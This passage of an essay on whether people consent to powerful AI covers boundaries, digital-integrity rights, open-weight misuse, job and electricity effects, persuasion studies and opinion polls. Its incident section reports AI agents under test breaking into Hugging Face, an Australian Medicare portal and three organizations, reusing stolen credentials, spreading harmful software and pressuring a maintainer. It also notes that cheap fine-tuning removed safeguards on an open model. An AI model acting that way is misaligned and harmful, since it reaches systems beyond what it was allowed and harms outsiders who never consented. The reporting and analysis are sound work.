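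Critch compares a helpful AI system to an electrician. Being let into a house to repair the wiring doesn't entitle the electrician to sneak into the living room and unplug the heater, even if this would prevent an electrical fault. The same rule would forbid a stranger from forcing laser eye surgery on someone for their own good.

A rule against crossing boundaries would not protect the translator, since a cheaper competitor crosses no boundary of hers. The rule also needs a way to deal with small crossings, because every power station puts a few particles into its neighbours' lungs. If AI systems had to avoid all such effects, they could hardly do anything. Critch treats boundaries as approximate and thinks slight crossings can be harmless, but somebody would still have to decide which ones are slight. In a border dispute, the two sides disagree about where the boundary is.

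The idea also depends on developers building AI systems that respect boundaries. If the weights are open, a user who finds this inconvenient could try to train his copy to ignore those boundaries.

### Legal rights to refuse

A law can protect people even from systems whose makers have no interest in boundaries. European Union data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to some important decisions that a machine makes alone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The right has exceptions, including decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask a human to review the result.

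In June 2023 voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to "digital integrity" to their constitution. According to Nym's *Victory in Geneva! The Right to Digital Integrity incorporated into the constitution*, 94% voted in favour. Nym, a privacy software company, employs Alexis Roussel, the campaigner who came up with the idea, but Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right* also reports a majority of over 90%.

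A draft of the article from the Canton of Geneva lists online security, the right to be forgotten, protection against the use of people's data without their knowledge, and the right to an offline life ("droit à une vie hors-ligne"). According to Swissinfo, the offline right prevents state services from becoming entirely digital. The draft introduces the list with *notamment* ("in particular"), which allows judges to recognize other rights.

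The canton of Neuchâtel followed in November 2024, by 40,817 votes to 3,789, as The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024) reports. Turnout was below 29%, so only about a quarter of the electorate voted for the change.

These votes changed less than one might expect from the majorities. Geneva already had a directive that public services should be available both online and offline. According to a Canton of Geneva committee report, a Socialist member of the canton's parliament asked during the drafting whether the constitution's existing protection against misuse of data was enough. A member of the Swiss federal parliament called such a right "more symbolic than useful", and the parliament rejected a national version in 2023. But putting the rule in a constitution makes it harder for a later government to save money by closing in-person counters.

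An offline right would let a pensioner file her tax return on paper, but a clerk could still scan the form and let a program assess it. Campaigners in Zurich addressed this by also proposing a right "not to be judged by a machine". Even then, an overworked clerk might approve whatever the program recommended. The human service could also be so slow that few people could wait for it. Zurich's authorities have warned that keeping parallel services would be expensive.

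These rights work best where a particular office makes a decision about a particular person. They can help a customer whose insurer has refused a claim, if the law covers private firms, but not someone who catches an AI-designed virus.

### A right to shape AI

Mushkani and colleagues propose a "Right to AI", a collective right to help decide what AI systems are for, what data they use and how much risk is acceptable. They think it is not enough for people to be able to refuse AI or appeal against it. They take the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents should shape their cities instead of leaving this to experts and markets.

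Mushkani and colleagues base their case partly on the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. They also argue that minorities' values can disappear from large datasets, that a few companies could narrow what people read and believe, and that the public produced much of the data. They suggest local AI councils, public audits and data that communities manage together.

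Like Ovadya and colleagues, they rank arrangements by how much power each gives people. They want citizens to have more power than customer surveys, company consultations or rules set by a government provide, and they warn against "participation-washing", in which organizers invite people to speak but let them decide nothing.

A local council could have a lot of control over a school's AI tutor. Parents who disliked its history lessons could get the council to change them, which an individual right to correct mistakes wouldn't allow. But a family that wanted no tutor at all could still lose the vote. A council in Malawi also couldn't make a developer in California accept its limit on the risk of extinction, so a farmer there would have the least control over the most serious risk.

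### The worst user

Publishing a model's weights can itself be an imposition. One developer decides for everyone, can't reverse the decision and exposes people to whatever the worst user does with the model. This hardly matters if the model can do little harm, but it matters a great deal if the model can help someone make a weapon.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult, had more than 10,000 recruits in Japan by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. The historian Charles Townshend writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed far fewer, partly because its members lacked the skill to make and spread weapons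 effectively. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would provide that skill.

Even if any one user is very unlikely to be dangerous, a large enough group of users will probably include someone who is. Suppose one user in 100 million would try to cause a global catastrophe and could do it with a certain model. With 1,000 vetted users, the chance of including such a person would be about one in 100,000, even if the vetting achieved nothing. A billion users would include ten such people on average, and the chance of including none would be less than one in 20,000.

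Safeguards built into an open model may do little to prevent misuse. Nielsen reports that Kevin Esvelt, the gene drive researcher, needed only a few hundred dollars of extra training to make an existing open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Esvelt concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would give more people the ability to get biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were.

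The argument depends on whether there is a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's term for a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill most people. Nobody knows of one, and there may be none. If one exists, restricting access to AI may only delay its discovery. Nielsen doubts that armed forces would accept limits on what their AI could discover, and he expects other developers to build unrestricted systems too. His objection therefore applies to building superintelligence at all, though publishing it would take away most of the time left to prepare.

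### Whether defenders can keep up

Supporters of wide access reply that defenders get the technology too. A hospital can use an open model to look for flaws in its own software without asking permission. Nielsen grants that societies have usually allowed new technologies and fixed the problems as they appeared. For example, governments responded to the ozone hole with the Montreal Protocol. People can use AI to respond to new problems faster.

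He thinks this works only if dangers grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Admiral William Leahy, a former physics teacher who chaired the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Attackers can have an advantage over defenders even when both have equal access to AI. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 serious flaws, and the hospital has a 99% chance of fixing each one before a criminal finds it. If these chances are independent, the criminal still has a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw before it is fixed. Good security can stop him from getting far with a single flaw, but the hospital has to pay for it.

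Researchers could study the effect on hacking by comparing organizations before and after the release of a capable open model. They would need to know how quickly defenders fixed flaws, how often criminals exploited flaws before they were fixed, and whether small hospitals did as well as banks. Counting attacks alone would miss the flaws that defenders fixed in time. If small organizations were safer within months of each release, that would be a good reason to keep publishing such models.

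For biological weapons, researchers can usefully compare how people with an open model and similar people with only a search engine and textbooks perform on tasks with harmless organisms. Nielsen thinks it was once reasonable to say that AI added little to what anyone could look up, but that this is becoming less true. Researchers would also need to find out whether safeguards survive further training, and whether air filters and vaccines can stop a new disease before it spreads widely.

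Until researchers have those answers, a developer has good reason to hold back a model that can design viruses, because it can still publish the model later. Some patients may miss a treatment that the model would have helped to find, but the developer could reduce that harm by giving hospitals and researchers access in the meantime.

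## What has already reached people who did not choose AI

The translator, the illustrator and the farmer in Malawi are invented, but by the end of 2026 AI had affected real people and organizations that never chose it. Their cases are a rough test of whether refusing an AI system protects anyone from it. Nobody disputes that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, but economists still argue about how much AI is to blame for young programmers' trouble finding work.

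### Break-ins during tests

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems, though it did not know whose agent it was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts, but it had not finished checking whether the intruder had seen customers' data.

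Five days later, OpenAI said that one of its models had caused the breach. It had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier warning signs and that its agents had also reached other outsiders' systems.

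Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines the agents had entered, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. It also advised its users to change their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check their accounts. If a million users had each spent five minutes on this, the total would have been about 40 years of working time.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. Safeguards can therefore hinder the people they are supposed to protect, though Hugging Face does not think this is an argument against them.

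Australia's case began earlier, in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Researchers use the portal to look up totals, and it holds no private records about individuals. The agent saw health statistics and internal file names, some not public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

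Documents the government later gave to parliament show that news of the break-in spread slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI used an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first looked at the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and the public found out on 24 September.

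OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company can warn a possible victim before it has finished checking, even though checking billions of test and training runs takes time.

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. That is about one run in 23,500, but a company that runs so many tests will get some rare results. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and notified the organizations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and three days later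 it was still trying to contact the third.

In the most serious case, Claude got into a database and accessed several hundred rows of an organization's real data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside computers. One belonged to a security company that Claude didn't know existed, and Claude then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. The company could not have protected itself by refusing to deal with Anthropic.

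During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, an AI system pressured the maintainer of an open-source software project. Maintainers routinely deal with requests from strangers and often can't tell whether a person or an AI system wrote them, so they can't easily refuse to deal with AI.

There is little doubt that AI caused these incidents, because the companies have records of what their systems did. The known harm was modest. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the Medicare incident "relatively minor". For comparison, a cyberattack on the prescription service MediSecure, disclosed in 2024, exposed information about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

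The incidents show that a system can affect outsiders before its developer releases it. The Medicare agent was internal, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and one of the three Anthropic models involved was a research model. A referendum on releasing these systems would have come too late for the people they had already affected. Testing can be riskier than release in one respect, because developers often remove safeguards to see what a model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in these tests.

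### What the victims got

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic said it was helping the two organizations it had reached repair the damage and was in talks with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, about an outside review of what had happened.

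Australia's federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI will probably face no consequences, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to disclose the breach sooner. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that telling victims was currently at their discretion, and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

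On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. He promised compulsory reporting and a regulator able to impose significant penalties. The government will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review recommends only that officials consider reporting requirements, and that it sets no start date. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. If the bill passes, future victims should be told sooner, but it will do little for the victims of 2026.

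### Young workers

AI's effect on jobs is harder to measure, because no one records the people a company decides not to hire. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare employment in jobs with different degrees of exposure to AI. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement of workers.

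The 19% gap compares employment of young people in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If employment had grown by 10% in the other jobs, for example, it would have fallen by about 11% in the exposed ones. If it had grown by 25% in the other jobs, it would still have grown by about 1% in the exposed ones. Employers can also make much of the adjustment without firing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners.

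Several features of the data suggest that AI contributed to the gap. It opened after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and experienced workers in the same occupations did much better. In the 2025 study, the gap was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. The economists also compared workers within the same firms, so the gap is less likely to be only the result of some firms having a bad year.

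However, Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. Both findings could be right, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may take one in a shop. She then adds to the gap in exposed jobs but not to unemployment, though she may still have lost a lot of income and the start of a career. But if AI were shutting large numbers of graduates out of work altogether, it should show up in the unemployment figures.

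Another possible explanation is remote work. People do most of the exposed jobs on a computer, so they can do them from home, where beginners are harder to train. Firms might therefore have come to prefer experienced staff even without ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested this in 2025 by looking separately at jobs that people can't do remotely, and found a similar pattern. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the 19%.

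The evidence about translators is more direct. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States that had taken up Google Translate to different degrees. Each extra percentage point of use was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth in translators' employment. Places where more people use Google Translate may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the tool caused the slower growth. But it supports the worry about the translator, and the tool studied was far weaker than today's AI.

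If AI is responsible for even half of the gap, refusing to use it does not protect a young worker. A graduate who has never used a chatbot applies for the same shrinking number of jobs as one who uses AI every day, and may do worse if employers prefer applicants who know how to use it.

### Electricity bills

A person who boycotts AI still shares an electricity grid with the data centres that run it. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to ensure that enough power stations will be available. The price for the year beginning in June 2025 was about nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost to existing and expected data centres. That is roughly $140 for each person PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it.

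The figure covers all data centres, including those that store people's emails and films, so AI is responsible for only part of it. Extra demand also doesn't always raise prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, American states with faster growth in demand generally had smaller price increases. Much of a bill pays for wires and other fixed costs, which can be shared with new customers. Data centres are more likely to raise bills when they arrive faster than new power stations, as in PJM's case.

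Governments have started to respond. In July 2026 New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decisions. Texas paused grid approvals. In Australia, Anthony Albanese rejected a general pause and proposed requiring large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of their connections, so that household bills don't rise. His *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) presents this as a legal obligation.

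Making data centres pay is a good answer to the consent problem for this kind of cost, because a household that gets its $140 back is about where it would have been without the data centre. Money compensates less fully a neighbour who can't sleep because of the noise. A moratorium helps her more, at least for a year.

### Persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026 by Hackenburg and colleagues from the AI Security Institute, Oxford University and elsewhere, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations make the result harder to dismiss, because giving money away costs people something, while they can easily say they have changed their minds to please a researcher.

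The study was published as a preprint, before formal peer review. People in an experiment have agreed to take part and have a reason to finish the conversation, whereas someone at home can close the window after one sentence. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 British participants, also led by Hackenburg, some of the change in people's opinions remained a month later. The same study found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

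People who never talk to a chatbot can still be outvoted by people whom one has persuaded. Suppose a country would have voted by 51% to 49% to ban superintelligence, but 30% of voters talk to a chatbot that argues against the ban. If it changes the minds of one in ten of the ban's supporters among them, the ban loses by about 50.5% to 49.5%. Experiments on conversations show that AI can be this persuasive, at least with people who are willing to listen, but they don't show that it has changed the result of any election.

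### Benefits to people who refuse AI

Non-users have gained from AI too. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), Mozilla reported that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 security flaws found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anyone who installed the update got a safer browser, including people who think nobody should have built Mythos. Few would complain about this effect, although they had not agreed to it either.

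Another example is breast screening. In a Swedish trial with about 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read scans found 29% more cancers than radiologists working in the usual way, and had 44% fewer scan readings to do. A woman whose doctor finds her tumour early benefits whether or not she has ever used a chatbot. However, the program in this trial only reads scans, so it supports the case for narrow tools more than the case for building powerful AI.

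The same abilities can also make people less safe. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that AI has cut the time criminals take to exploit a software flaw after someone detects it from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. These figures are a politician's summary and may not be typical, but if they are roughly right, a fix mostly helps people who install it quickly. Someone who updates her computer once a month could be worse off than before, even though companies are finding and fixing more flaws.

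### Whether slow adoption leaves time to choose

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their staff around it, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as people and organizations can adapt, even if the technology improves very fast, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, people will have time to see what AI does and change the rules before it affects most parts of their lives.

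Adoption figures give them some support. A US Census Bureau survey found that 22% of American firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. At that pace, it would take nearly five years for half of firms to use it. But the survey counts a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot the same as a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. The 22% can therefore exaggerate how much AI has changed firms like the bakery. If the firms that use AI are large, the figure also understates how many people it affects.

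The figures are also a poor guide to effects that don't depend on how many firms adopt AI. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were being tested, so they would have done the same if no firm had adopted AI. Developers also build data centres for customers they hope to have, and grid operators have to prepare for the demand whether or not those customers arrive. Competition can reduce a translator's income once translation agencies adopt AI, even if most other firms never do.

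Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the break-ins were ordinary security failures, which societies know how to deal with. Better security would probably have prevented much of the harm without any limits on AI. The Medicare portal was outdated, Claude used only basic techniques against the three organizations, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre found that existing defences, when properly set up, still made AI attacks harder. But the attack on Hugging Face involved a more capable model than those the public could use, so defences that are adequate against today's released models may not be enough against those developers are testing.

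Slow adoption would give voters and governments time to decide how AI enters schools, offices and hospitals, though this helps only if they use that time. It would give them much less control over what developers do in their laboratories meanwhile. Australia's government responded fairly quickly to the Medicare break-in, but its law will come at least six months afterward, and developers will have trained more capable models by then.

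### What it would have cost to stay out of reach

People could easily avoid some of these effects. A Hugging Face user worried about her data could have closed her account and used another website. Someone who doesn't want a chatbot to persuade her can refuse to talk to one, although canvassers may soon send AI-written messages without labelling them.

An Australian could have stayed out of Medicare's statistics only by going without public health insurance and paying for her own doctors, which could easily cost thousands of dollars a year. The three organizations that Claude entered could have spent more on security to defend themselves against AI systems, and probably should have. Refusing to buy or use those systems would have cost them less but would not have protected them.

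A household can avoid rising electricity prices by moving or by buying solar panels and batteries, but these usually cost far more than the $140 they would save in a year. The young programmer's way out is the most expensive. She could train as a nurse, which is less exposed to AI, but this would mean several years of tuition fees and little income, and she might not want to be a nurse. If she objects instead to a law that AI helped to pass, she can avoid it only by leaving the country.

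## What people say when they are asked

Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people about parts of the question of whether they agree to powerful AI, but nobody has asked everyone in the world. Most Americans say AI is moving too fast. Far fewer want to stop it for good, and how many say so depends heavily on which other answers the poll offers.

### Slowing down

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the speed of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% called it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans called it too fast. When Reuters/Ipsos asked about a slowdown, 55% called it good and 13% called it bad.

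An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the share saying "too fast" at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Two pollsters with different samples can easily differ by seven points, so the lower figure in September doesn't show that people had become less worried. The worry also predates the break-ins of 2026. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up, as Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports.

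People can mean different things when they say AI is moving "too fast." One person may say it because her son's school has started using chatbots, and another because he thinks superintelligence will kill his family. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll about the use of AI, not its development, and 6 in 10 registered voters again said it was moving too quickly. Many people may not distinguish between use and development.

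### Stopping

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States needed AI to compete. Respondents also saw some hope of medical breakthroughs.

A week earlier, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, had published a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters on the Sanders–Casar proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, and that 63% of Republicans were in favour. The two polls are compatible, since someone can want a program that reads X-rays and still not want superintelligence. But Data for Progress asked about a temporary pause and a permanent ban together, so voters who liked only the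 pause had to accept or reject both. The 68% figure therefore probably overstates support for the permanent ban.

The AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June gives a better idea of how a ban compares with other options. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) prints the full questionnaire. Voters chose between two policies at a time:

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
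| Required safety measures, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Required safety measures, or a ban | 66% to 21% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

The ban would apply to systems more powerful than today's until research showed that they were safe. An AI company could accurately quote the second row to show that Americans reject a ban, and a campaigner could just as accurately quote the third to show that they want one. The poll is a real example of the problem with a ballot that leaves out the middle option.

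Companies may also be unable to deliver the middle option. It would require them to build in guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for superintelligence. Some voters may have thought they were choosing safe AI over a ban, when the guardrails could fail. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. At least 48% of the sample must have both agreed with this and preferred safety measures to a ban. If companies can't show they can control such AI, these people have in effect asked for a ban on it.

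Another survey let people say that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence, commissioned the research firm Bryson Gillette to interview 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% said developers should never build "superhuman AI". Including them, 64% wanted it built either never or only after somebody had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, which is roughly what is happening now.

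The AI Policy Institute also commissioned an earlier poll with a blunter question. In September 2023, 63% of 1,118 Americans told YouGov that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

### Who should decide

Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. The most popular answers were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, followed by technology companies. None of these is a public vote, so people who want to slow AI down may prefer to leave the decision to someone they trust rather than hold a referendum.

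Many people distrust the institutions that might regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But in the Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and about 4 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue. One in five people in the Bryson Gillette survey trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

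### Outside the United States

Politico commissioned the British firm Public First to survey more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries on 13–15 September 2026. Respondents chose between the view that AI is already good enough, so developers should pause to reduce the risks, and the view that developers should continue in order to gain significant benefits. Across the countries, between 45% and 51% chose the pause and between 31% and 40% chose to continue, according to Irtafax (2026). Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between, according to To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026).

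The pause was the more popular of two answers, but this does not establish the majority for suspending development that Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes. Even the highest figure, 50.8%, is too close to half when the margin of error is 2.2 points. People also had no middle option, and the AI Policy Institute's results suggest that many would have chosen one.

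In the American part of the poll, some people who feared AI did not support a pause in its development. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. These groups total 63%, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw at least a moderate risk without supporting a pause. Some may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that a pause wouldn't work. "Moderate" could also mean a 30% chance to one person and a 1% chance to another.

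Western Europeans and North Americans make up a small part of the people at risk. Surveys elsewhere are rarer and mostly ask about milder things. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI*, including 28,333 adults outside the United States, some of whom were interviewed face to face in Argentina, Brazil, India and Indonesia. No more than 30% of adults in any country were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. Brazilians were among the most concerned.

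Public First also polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, South Africa, India, Vietnam and Mexico. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. This suggests that the worry is not confined to rich countries. But the results don't show whether a Nigerian would accept a pause that delayed cheap medicine, and neither survey included Malawi.

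### Why the answers differ

People's answers can depend heavily on the alternative they are offered. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute tested support for a ban on local data centres against different alternatives, keeping the wording of the ban the same. It found that 57% of voters chose the ban over data centres with no special rules for AI, but only 38% chose it when the alternative included safety rules and retraining for workers.

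People can also misunderstand a question. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 23% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have meant it, but others probably lost track of the negatives and meant that extinction would be bad.

Sponsors choose the questions, and several of these sponsors want stricter rules for AI. *The AI Safety Majority* claims that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but the question that produced the 78–8 result mentioned no cost of the safety measures. When the institute asked about government testing of AI models and included the critics' warning that testing could slow American development, support was 59%. The policies were different, so the warning can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it.

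Polls by the Associated Press, CBS and Fox News also found that people wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too quickly. These organizations are not campaigning for a pause, so the sponsors' views don't explain the general pattern.

Polls that mention competition with China give mixed results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and only 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But most people in the CBS poll wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China even though they also wanted to slow down, which is possible only if China slows down too. When the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on safety standards, and warned that China might carry on without restrictions, 55% were in favor and 26% were opposed.

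People outside the two leading countries have less of a lead to lose, and in several of the six countries that Politico polled, more people accepted than rejected falling behind if it meant developing AI more responsibly. Almost half of Donald Trump's voters thought the United States should stay ahead even if that meant taking risks, but his voters overall still favoured a pause by 44% to 40%. Among Kamala Harris's voters, the split was 58% to 28%.

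Many Americans are also unsure whether the United States or China leads in AI. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 Americans, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was and 33% weren't sure (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Most estimates put American companies some months ahead. A voter who thinks China is ahead may oppose a pause because she expects her country to fall further behind. If she learned that the United States was ahead, she might decide that it had time to pause.

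Bryson Gillette gave its respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI either never or only after proof of safety, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, the quiz asked whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so someone who had read a lot about the dangers would score higher. The result therefore partly shows that people who know about the dangers worry about them. People who described themselves as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, with 46% supporting it. They may know more than the quiz measured, or they may overestimate themselves. Many of them also work in the industry.

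### Why a poll is not consent

If a hospital surveys a thousand adults and 70% say they would have a certain operation, the surgeon still has to ask the next patient, who may be one of the other 30%. Even if the patient told the pollster she would have the operation, she was giving an opinion, not permission to operate on her.

Polls on AI differ from consent in three ways. First, developers don't have to act on the answers. When 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, no company had to slow down, and the 30% who said never to superhuman AI bear the same risk from it as everyone else. Second, respondents learn much less than a patient would before agreeing to treatment. Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI before asking about it, but the description was brief and respondents couldn't ask questions. Third, a thousand people can represent a country's opinions quite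 well, but they have no authority to accept a risk for everyone else.

A poll can still be evidence against a claim of consent. A developer could appeal to hypothetical consent, as surgeons do with unconscious patients, and say that most people would agree to superintelligence if asked. The Bryson Gillette survey suggests that most people in the United States would not agree to it on the present terms. They might agree on better terms, since two thirds of respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build it.

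### Giving people more time

Some researchers and companies have tried to find out what people think after more reflection, or to let them help write rules for AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants could vote on one another's suggestions and add their own. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in some areas this model was less biased than one trained on the company's own rules.

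The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company later added a principle about respecting disabled people's rights to the constitution of its public models. But Landemore, a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, complains that Anthropic went back to its old method for the constitution it published in January 2026. A small internal team wrote it, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself. The 2023 participants could propose rules for a chatbot, such as never giving medical advice, but they couldn't decide that Anthropic shouldn't build it, because the question was based on the premise that it would.

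Other companies' exercises had similar limits. In 2022 Meta held small online discussions about harassment in its virtual reality platform, with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. In 2023 and 2024 it held two forums on generative AI, each with over 1,000 people, on subjects such as how long to keep users' data. Landemore thinks Meta's forums proved that large-scale deliberation works, but she doesn't name anything Meta changed as a result. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of collecting public views on how people should use AI. Landemore advised that programme, and says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done. None of these subjects allowed people to reject the technology itself.

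The Collective Intelligence Project has held a series of Global Dialogues. In each one, about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions on topics such as their trust in AI. Their answers serve as advice to developers and governments, who are free to ignore it.

In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. This was a far larger group than any pollster reached, but they were all Claude users, who had already chosen to use AI. The survey therefore left out people who are affected by AI but don't use it, including those who refuse to on principle.

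In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published five studies, with 2,508 participants, that adapted Rawls's thought experiment for real people. In one version, people played a game in which each member of a group harvested trees, and some had much better land than others. An AI assistant could either help the worst-off player or raise the group's total harvest by helping those already doing well. Some participants chose between these principles before they knew which land they would get, and others chose afterwards.

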